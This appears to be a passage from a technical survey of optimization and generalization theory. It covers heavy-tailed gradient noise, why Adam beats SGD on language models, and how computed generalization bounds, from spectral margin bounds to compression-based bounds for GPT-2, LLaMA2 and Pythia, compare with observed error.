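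The experiment does not isolate the effect of the tail. The random factor is never below 0.5 and averages 1.75, so it increases the ordinary noise as well as the extremes, and no run added Gaussian noise of a similar typical size for comparison. Since smaller mini-batches alone raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by five points, more noise of any kind might have helped. The successful runs also had sub-Gaussian gradients, because they clipped the gradient at length 20. Its projection onto any unit vector therefore lies between −20 and 20, so by Hoeffding's lemma the sub-Gaussian constant is at most 20.

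### Removing the noise

Heavy-tailed noise is also a proposed explanation for Adam's success. Adam rescales each coordinate of the gradient by a running estimate of its size. It usually trains transformers much better than SGD does, but its advantage on convolutional image models is smaller. Zhang and colleagues, who found heavy-tailed noise in BERT, suggested in 2020 that this noise causes the difference, because rare huge gradients disrupt SGD more than they disrupt Adam.

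If they are right, Adam's lead should shrink as the noise disappears. Kunstner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap*, tested this by increasing the mini-batch until it contained essentially the whole training set, which leaves no sampling noise. They used three language tasks and two image tasks and tuned the step size for each optimizer and batch size. They also checked that the trends held without dropout, the other source of randomness in the transformers.

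Adam's lead over SGD did not shrink as the noise fell, and on the language tasks it grew. Adam made more progress per step with less noise, while SGD made about the same progress per step at most batch sizes. Noise therefore cannot be the main reason for Adam's lead in full-batch training. Kunstner and colleagues do not rule out that heavy tails affect training with small mini-batches, where their matched comparison had to stop after one pass through the data.

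They also tried *sign descent*, which uses only the sign of each parameter's gradient and moves every parameter by the same amount. With momentum, it closed most of the gap to Adam in full-batch training, but with small mini-batches it could be worse than SGD.

In a small mini-batch, the gradient for a rare word's bias can have the wrong sign. Suppose a word occurs once in 1,000 words and the model gives it a probability of 1 in 10,000. Its bias should rise, and the gradient over the full training set has the right sign for this. But about 90% of mini-batches of 100 words don't contain the word, and in each of these the sign of the gradient makes the optimizer lower the bias.

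### Changing how common the classes are

Rare words can slow gradient descent even without noise. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) showed this by making the class frequencies in image data as unequal as word frequencies in language.

On ordinary MNIST, full-batch gradient descent and Adam both brought the training loss of a convolutional network to zero. A second version of the dataset added about 10,000 classes with five images each, made by copying digits and adding a barcode in the corner. These rare classes made up half the data. Gradient descent made almost no progress on them, while Adam learned both the rare classes and the original digits.

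They repeated the comparison on ImageNet, using one subset with equal class frequencies and another of similar size in which the k-th most common class had frequency proportional to 1/k. SGD and Adam performed similarly on the first subset, but Adam was clearly better on the second. This was true for both a ResNet and a vision transformer, so the transformer architecture alone did not produce the gap.

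A simple calculation shows why rare classes are slow to learn. Suppose class k has frequency π and its own parameter w, and contributes πw²/2 to the average loss. Gradient descent with step size η multiplies w by 1 − ηπ at each step. If the most common class has frequency 0.1, a step size of 10 brings its w to zero in one step, and a step size above 20 makes it diverge. For a class with frequency 0.00001, the same step size of 10 takes about 6,900 steps to halve w. Sign descent moves both parameters at the same speed.

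The obstacle in this example is smoothness, not the tail of the noise. The most common class sets the smoothness constant at 0.1, but the loss is 10,000 times less curved in the direction of the rare class. Giving more weight to rare classes in the loss improved SGD, as expected under this explanation. But imbalance does not always slow gradient descent. If the inputs are nearly orthogonal, gradient descent learns each example independently and fits all classes quickly. Kunstner and colleagues also expect other properties of the data and architectures to contribute to Adam's advantage.

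These experiments offer another explanation for the correlation that Zhang and colleagues observed. Rare words slow down gradient descent and may also lengthen the tail of the noise, so long-tailed noise and a large advantage for Adam can occur together even if the noise does not cause the advantage.

### Sign-based optimizers in theory

More recent theorems return to the noise. Yu and colleagues prove that several sign-based optimizers converge even when the gradient noise has infinite variance. One is a form of sign descent that uses the sign of a running average of gradients. Another is Muon, which applies the matrix equivalent by setting all the singular values of its update to 1. If the noise has a finite moment of order p, between 1 and 2, the average size of the gradient after T steps is at most of order

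T^(−(p−1)/(3p−2)).

Reducing it tenfold takes 10,000 times as many steps if p = 2 and 100,000 times as many if p = 1.5. No method can achieve a better rate in general under these assumptions. The running average matters because it combines many mini-batches before the method takes the sign, which reduces the problem with rare words described above.

Yu and colleagues present the result as a justification for using sign-based optimizers instead of Adam in language modelling. It shows that these optimizers tolerate heavy tails, but so does clipped SGD, which achieves the same rate in T. Adam has no comparable guarantee, and Chezhegov and colleagues proved in 2025 that it can converge poorly under heavy-tailed noise. However, a worst-case theorem doesn't establish which optimizer performs best on a real language model.

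The theorem also does not explain the full-batch experiments, in which sign descent did well without any noise. Yu and colleagues cite both papers by Kunstner's group as evidence of heavy-tailed noise in language models, but in those papers the group attributes most of Adam's advantage to something else. The two accounts are compatible. Sign-based updates may help mainly because they move rare and common parameters at similar speeds, and their tolerance of noise may preserve this advantage with smaller mini-batches.

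### Inputs with the same covariance

Theorists often replace real features with Gaussian ones that have the same mean and covariance. In *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions*, Adomaityte, Sicuro and Vivo (2023) examined when this gives the wrong answer. Their task is to separate two clouds of points with a linear classifier. Each point is the centre of its cloud plus a Gaussian vector whose variance is drawn at random, separately for each point. Changing the distribution of that variance lets them vary the tail index while keeping the covariance fixed.

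Simulations with 1,000 features closely matched learning curves derived for the limit in which the number of examples n and the number of features d grow in proportion.

Heavier tails lowered the test error when the covariance stayed the same. A few distant points account for much of the variance, so the rest must lie closer to the centre. With a tail index of 3 and an average variance of 1, half the points have a variance below 0.42. Under Bartl and Mendelson's theorem, problems with the same covariance have the same upper bound on the number of examples needed, but their actual errors can differ.

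The effect reverses if heavy-tailed points replace part of a Gaussian cloud and the remaining points are not shrunk, so whether heavy tails help or hurt depends on what is held fixed. Adomaityte and colleagues replaced a fraction of the Gaussian points with points from a distribution with infinite variance, and the test error rose with that fraction. Half of the replacements were drawn with a variance above 4.4, compared with 1 for the Gaussian points, so even a typical replacement was harder to classify.

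Assuming Gaussian data also leads to the wrong choice of regularisation when the tails are heavier. For two Gaussian clouds of equal size, the best penalty on the squared length of the weights is infinitely strong. If the clouds have a tail index of 4 and the same covariance, the best penalty is finite and depends on n/d.

One Gaussian prediction holds for features with any tails. If the labels are random and there is no penalty, the average training loss under squared loss u²/2 approaches (1 − d/n)/2 when n exceeds d, even if the features have infinite variance. The n labels, each 1 or −1, form a vector of squared length n. Least squares removes the part of this vector that lies in the d-dimensional space spanned by the features. For random labels, that part has expected squared length d however long the feature vectors are, leaving a residual of expected squared length n − d. With twice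 as many examples as features, the loss is 1/4 for both Gaussian and heavy-tailed inputs. The share of training points that the classifier mislabels, however, depends on the tails.

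## Computed generalization bounds compared with observed error

Inserting measured constants into a generalization bound gives a number that we can compare with the error on held-out data. For most bounds proposed for neural networks, that number is far above 100%. When the loss lies between 0 and 1, the bound is this large because of the Lipschitz constant and the size of the hypothesis class. Heavy tails are not a cause in this case, because the sub-Gaussian parameter σ is at most 1/2. The usual loss for language models is unbounded, so the tails matter there too.

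### Margins and layer norms

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, bound a classifier's error using its margins. The *margin* on an example is the score of the correct label minus the highest other score. For any γ > 0, the error rate on new examples is at most the share of training examples with a margin of γ or less, plus a term of order

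C·R/(γ√n), where R = (s₁ · s₂ · … · s_D) · (Σ (aᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3))^(3/2),

up to logarithmic factors and a small term for the confidence level. C is the root-mean-square length of the inputs, sᵢ is the norm of the i-th of D weight matrices (its Lipschitz constant), and aᵢ is the sum of the lengths of that matrix's rows. This form assumes activations with a Lipschitz constant of 1, such as ReLU.

The formula resembles the bound 2LBC/√n for linear predictors, with 1/γ in place of L and R in place of the weight length B. Here 1/γ is the steepness of a ramp loss that falls from 1 to 0 as the margin rises from 0 to γ.

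The Lipschitz constant multiplies this bound, whereas it appeared only inside a logarithm in the covering argument for a ball of parameters. The difference arises because Bartlett and colleagues cover the outputs of each layer instead of its parameters. The logarithm of the covering number then hardly depends on the number of parameters, but it grows as 1/ε². Later layers can magnify an error in an early layer by the product of their norms, so ε has to shrink by the same factor.

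If each of 20 layers has a norm of 3, the product of the norms is about 3.5 billion, and the second factor of R is at least 89. With 50,000 inputs of length 1 and γ = 1, the term C·R/(γ√n) is then at least about 1.4 billion, far above 1, the largest possible error rate.

*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a margin bound can't leave out the norms, because multiplying every score by 10 would then lower the bound tenfold without changing any prediction. The ratio R/γ, which includes the norms, stays the same under this rescaling.

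Bartlett and colleagues tested whether the bound follows the observed error, though they did not expect its numerical value to be useful. They trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with real and with random labels. The product of the norms rose with the gap between test and training error, and was larger for random labels. It also kept growing after the gap had levelled off, but dividing it by the margin removed this growth. By normalized margin, MNIST was easier than CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-100 was about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, did not visibly change the normalized margins. This is consistent with the bound, because weight decay usually has only a small effect on test error too. They rescaled the curves to compare their shapes, so the agreement is not evidence that the bound is the right size.

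### Slopes measured on the training data

A network's measured slopes near its data are usually far below the product of its layer norms. In *Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation*, Wei and Ma (2019) replace this product in the bound with two quantities measured on the training data: J, the largest norm of the Jacobian between any two layers, and t, the largest length of any input or hidden layer's output.

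The quantities J and t depend on the sample, but a uniform-convergence proof requires a class fixed in advance, so Wei and Ma modify the loss. The modified loss equals the original as long as every Jacobian and hidden output stays within a set limit. It rises to 1 as any of them goes from its limit to twice that limit, and stays at 1 beyond. If the limits are the largest values on the training data, the modified loss equals the original there and is never lower on new data, so a bound on its population risk also covers the original loss.

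The modified loss is flat wherever the network is too steep, so its Lipschitz constant is only polynomial in J, t and the depth. The proof also assumes that the Jacobians change at a bounded rate, which requires smooth activations and excludes ReLU. An earlier bound by Nagarajan and Kolter covers ReLU, but it requires every neuron's input to stay away from zero, and in practice some inputs are too close to zero.

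A bound that grows only polynomially with depth can still be too large to be useful. In its simplified form, Wei and Ma's bound contains a term of at least r³J²t/√n for r weight matrices, ignoring constants. With 20 matrices and 50,000 examples, this term is 36 even if J and t are both 1. The full theorem is less crude, and its main term was sensitive to a change that matters in practice. It was much larger for a residual network trained without batch normalization than for one trained with it. Wei and Ma also found that penalizing the Jacobians during training improved test performance.

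### Bounds that grow with the sample

A bound that is too large by a constant factor could still explain how error falls with more data. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that bounds can fail to explain even this trend. They trained fully connected networks with 5 layers of 1,024 neurons on MNIST samples of different sizes, using SGD with one example per step. Training stopped once the network classified 99% of the sample correctly with a margin of at least 10.

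As the number of training examples n increased, the test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43), while the bound of Bartlett and colleagues and a similar one by Neyshabur and colleagues grew at least as fast as n^0.68. With ten times as much data, the error falls by a factor of about 2.7 and the bounds rise by a factor of at least 4.8. The bounds grew because the product of the layer norms increased about in proportion to n, which more than offset the division by √n.

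The bounds behaved better with larger mini-batches. Bounds based on the number of parameters also fall with n, but they are still too large to be informative. One such bound, of order depth times width divided by √n, is about 21 for this network and 60,000 images, while an error rate cannot exceed 1.

### A classifier that defeats uniform convergence

Nagarajan and Kolter then constructed a problem in which uniform convergence fails whatever norm is used. Each input has a few features that determine its label y, which is −1 or 1, and D further features of pure Gaussian noise with a total variance of 32. A single gradient step on each example produces the learned weight vector, which is the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label.

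Take n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000, and consider the score multiplied by the true label, which is positive when the prediction is correct. The informative features contribute 4 to it on every example. The noise features affect three kinds of example differently:

| Example | Contribution of the noise features | Total |
|---|---|---|
| From the training sample | About 32, since the weights contain this example's own noise | About 36 |
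| New | Random, with mean 0 and standard deviation about 1 | About 4, give or take 1 |
| From the training sample, with the noise features' signs reversed | About −32 | About −28 |

The classifier makes no training errors and misclassifies about 0.004% of new examples. But it misclassifies every example in the sign-reversed sample, which was as likely to occur as the real one because Gaussian noise is symmetric.

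This makes a two-sided uniform bound uninformative. Such a bound may ignore a set of unlucky samples with total probability δ, but it must ignore the same set for every classifier. If δ is at most 1/4, a sample and its reversed version both remain with probability at least 1/2. For some such pair, the classifier learned from the first sample has an error rate near 0 in the population and 100% on the second sample, so the bound must be close to 1. This holds even if the class contains only the classifiers learned from the remaining samples, and nearly all of those classifiers generalize well.

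Nagarajan and Kolter drew two classes from spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions and trained a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons on up to 65,536 points. Test error fell roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of training points. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all the moved points. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have tiny fluctuations around the training data.

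The result shows that two-sided uniform convergence cannot always explain why a trained network generalizes, however cleverly the class is chosen. It does not disprove any published bound, and it leaves open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularization such as weight decay. It is also consistent with the theorem that uniform convergence is necessary for learnability in classification. As *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) notes, learnability concerns a whole class of problems, while the example concerns one algorithm on one distribution.

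A one-sided bound would in principle avoid this problem, because if every classifier in the class has a population error below 0.01%, none can have a population error more than 0.01% above its empirical error. But Rademacher complexity, a standard tool, is still large here because it controls deviations in both directions. Nagarajan and Kolter show that PAC-Bayesian bounds, which are usually stated as one-sided, also become nearly vacuous in this example.

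Two replies keep uniform convergence but apply it differently. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy proposed in 2020 to apply it to a simpler surrogate for the learned classifier and to bound the difference between the surrogate and the classifier separately. In the linear example, setting the noise weights to zero gives a surrogate with very few parameters. Nagarajan and Kolter had considered this surrogate and objected that a bound on it does not fully explain why the original classifier generalizes. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, also in 2020, suggested requiring uniform convergence only for predictors with zero error on the sample. This removes the obstacle above because the classifier has 100% error on the reversed sample. They used the idea to explain a case of noisy linear regression in which two-sided bounds fail.

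### Ranking networks by their bounds

A vacuous bound might still help predict which of two networks generalizes better. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested 40 complexity measures on more than 10,000 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They varied seven settings, including depth, width, step size and weight decay, and trained every network to the same training loss.

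Their main statistic compares networks that differ in only one setting, because a measure can otherwise score well by tracking something irrelevant. A measure that ranked networks by depth alone, and ordered networks of equal depth at random, would have an overall rank correlation of 0.36 with the generalization gap. When only one setting changes at a time, its average correlation is 0.11.

The bound based on the product of layer norms had a strong negative correlation with the generalization gap, so networks with a higher bound tended to generalize better. This is consistent with the AlexNet experiments, which compared real with random labels and early with late training, because a measure can distinguish an easy data set from a hard one and still rank networks trained on the same data set in the wrong order. The best measures in the study used the sharpness of the training loss.

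*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) objects to judging measures by averages, which can hide consistent failures. It compares 24 measures from the same family and measures how often each one predicts the direction in which generalization changes, separately for many experimental conditions. Every measure's prediction was always wrong in at least one condition. Several measures were fairly reliable in 90% of the conditions on SVHN alone, but none was reliable across both SVHN and CIFAR-10.

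### Smoothing the predictions of a language model

A language model's usual loss is log loss, averaged over tokens and measured in bits. This loss is unbounded, and Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) note in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* that it has no obvious sub-Gaussian tail. Any given model's loss has a limit because the number of possible inputs is finite, but that limit is closely related to the Lipschitz constant and grows exponentially with the number of layers.

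They avoid the problem with *prediction smoothing*, which mixes the model's prediction p with a uniform distribution over the V tokens of the vocabulary:

smoothed probability = (1 − α)p + α/V.

The loss is then at most log₂(V/α). For GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and α = 0.01, this is about 22.3 bits, so σ is at most about 11.1. Smoothing raises a token's loss by at most 0.015 bits, because it multiplies the token's probability by at least 0.99. Unlike clipping the loss, smoothing changes the predictor, so anyone who wants the guarantee can use the smoothed model.

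The rest of the argument is a union bound in which compressible models count for more. Before seeing the data, fix a code that assigns a string of bits to every possible model. If a model takes B bits and the smoothed loss lies in an interval of width Δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ its population risk exceeds its empirical risk by at most about

Δ√((B ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)),

apart from a small addition for encoding the length of the string.

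Tokens in the same text are not independent, so Lotfi and colleagues treat each document as one example. With 10 million documents and Δ = 22.2, keeping the penalty to 1 bit then requires compressing the model to about 7 kilobytes. By comparison, GPT-2 small's 124 million parameters take up about 250 megabytes at 16 bits each.

To get close to this size, they trained GPT-2 small from scratch with their method, SubLoRA, which restricts how the weights can vary by combining low-rank updates to the weight matrices with a random low-dimensional subspace. The table compares SubLoRA with its two ingredients and with ordinary training. Guessing uniformly at random gives 15.62 bits, so any bound above that is vacuous.

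| Training of GPT-2 small | Bound (bits per token) | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| Low-rank updates only | 13.09 | 11.21 |
| Random subspace only | 14.59 | 13.85 |
| Ordinary | 70.76 | 4.35 |

The bound is close to the observed loss for the compressed models, but these are poor language models, and the SubLoRA model often writes ungrammatical text. For the good model, the bound is more than four times the loss of random guessing. SubLoRA models with up to 849 million parameters had slightly better bounds, between 11.95 and 12.10 bits, so a larger architecture does not necessarily weaken the guarantee if the compressed size stays small.

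### From documents to tokens

A training set contains far more tokens than documents. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) uses every token as a data point. It replaces Hoeffding's bound with Azuma's inequality, which allows each token to depend on the earlier ones. Azuma's inequality requires only that the difference between a token's loss and its expected loss given the preceding text stay within a known range.

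With 1.2 trillion tokens, this gives useful bounds for publicly released models that write fluent text, after rounding each weight to about 2 bits. The bound is 4.28 bits for LLaMA2-7B, 4.51 for LLaMA2-13B and 6.39 for LLaMA2-70B, compared with 14.97 for random guessing. For GPT-2 small, with similar rounding and 9 billion tokens, the bound is 7.61 bits. Comparing this with the loss of 4.35 bits in the table above gives a rough idea of the gap, although that loss is for a model without rounding.

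Larger LLaMA2 models have weaker bounds because the penalty grows with the square root of the compressed size. At 2 bits per weight and Δ = 20, the penalty is about 1.3 bits for the model with 7 billion parameters and 4.0 bits for the one with 70 billion. This increase outweighs the larger model's lower training loss.

The gain comes from a change in what the theorem guarantees. The document-level bound covers new documents, whereas the token-level bound holds the training contexts fixed and covers only new draws of the next token. If a context allows only one continuation, the new draw is the same token, so a model that has memorised the passage does well on it without having learned anything general.

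Lotfi and colleagues respond that most contexts allow many continuations, especially at the start of a sentence. They also estimated the redrawn loss for GPT-2 models of several sizes and found that it had a 98% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. This supports the redrawn loss as a measure of quality, but the evidence comes from a few closely related models, and the theorem still gives no guarantee for new contexts.

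### Using the variance of the loss

Azuma's inequality, like Hoeffding's lemma, uses only the range of the loss. A language model's loss on most tokens is far below the maximum of about 22 bits, so a bound that also uses the variance, as Bernstein's inequality does, should be tighter. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor et al., 2025) proves such a bound for dependent tokens, and every term in it can be computed from the training data.

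Let c be the compressed size of the model, in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits), divided by the number of training tokens. The expected loss of a smoothed and rounded version of the model, again for redrawn tokens in training contexts, is at most

training loss + c·ln V + v√c + √(2c) + (increase in loss from rounding),

where v measures how far the losses vary around the values that the model itself predicts. The term √(2c) is the cost of smoothing. The range of the loss now multiplies c instead of √c, which helps when c is small.

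Finzi and colleagues give an example with 20 training tokens per parameter, roughly the best ratio for a fixed amount of computation. With 3 bits per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000, c is about 0.1. The four terms added to the training loss are about 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1 nats, which sum to about 1.8. With a training loss of around 2 nats, the bound is about 3.8 nats, compared with 11 for random guessing. Azuma's inequality alone would give a penalty of about 3 nats at the same c.

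The evaluation used models from the Pythia family, which ranges from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with each parameter rounded to 4 bits. It excluded the largest model because rounding degraded it too much. Both the bound and the observed loss improved with model size. Most of the remaining gap comes from c·ln V and the loss added by smoothing, which do not shrink if the numbers of tokens and bits per parameter stay fixed. Training on more text per parameter shrinks both. With 200 tokens per parameter, the total gap would be about 0.4 nats if rounding still added 0.1.

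Finzi and colleagues also bound the information in a model by how much its loss falls during training. This measure grows roughly as the square root of the number of parameters, so c falls as models and data grow together. It gives weaker bounds than counting bits at the sizes they tested, but they expect it to give tighter ones somewhere above 20 billion parameters.

These token-level bounds don't require the tokens to be independent, but they assume that new tokens come from the same process as the training text, so they don't cover a change of topic or source. They apply to how well the model predicts existing text and don't measure the quality of the text it writes.

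### Bounds from 2026

In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) measure a model's complexity by its internal features. They use a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites another network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Their bound counts the ways to choose the set of features active on ordinary text. They tested it on 70,000 sequences of 32 tokens.

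| Model | Loss when restricted to the active features | Bound | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 7.37 bits | 14.84 bits | 15.62 bits |
| Gemma-2B | 6.43 bits | 13.60 bits | 17.97 bits |

The bounds are nonvacuous but much weaker than necessary. The model is fixed before the test data arrive, so Hoeffding's bound applies directly and would add only about 0.08 bits to the observed loss of GPT-2 Small. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that the direct bound is tighter, but argue that theirs links generalization to the model's structure.

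That link is weak in the GPT-2 result, where the active set contains 24,399 of the dictionary's 24,576 features, so the complexity term reflects the dictionary's size rather than sparsity. The term also overcounts, because choosing which 24,399 features to keep is the same as choosing which 177 to leave out. Counting the possible choices of those 177 instead would reduce the term from about 7 bits to 1.4, and the bound to about 9.3.

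*Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2026) derives a rate of convergence from assumptions about text. In its model, the probability of the next token depends on one function shared by all documents and another specific to each document. Both functions take vectors that represent recent tokens, have bounded values, and satisfy a smoothness condition that includes Lipschitz continuity as a special case. The theorem covers empirical risk minimization (ERM) over transformers that have clipped outputs and predict only the last token of each document.

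One term in their bound decreases as n^(−2β/(2β + k)), where n is the number of documents, β is the degree of smoothness, and k is the number of inputs to the shared function. For a Lipschitz function, β is 1. If the function depends on four tokens with ten coordinates each, k is 40, and using ten times as many documents reduces this term by only about 10%.

Kong and colleagues leave the constants unspecified and do not evaluate the bound for any trained model. They also point out that real text violates their assumptions, because most tokens have a negligible probability of coming next, while bounded functions keep the probabilities of all tokens within a fixed ratio of one another.
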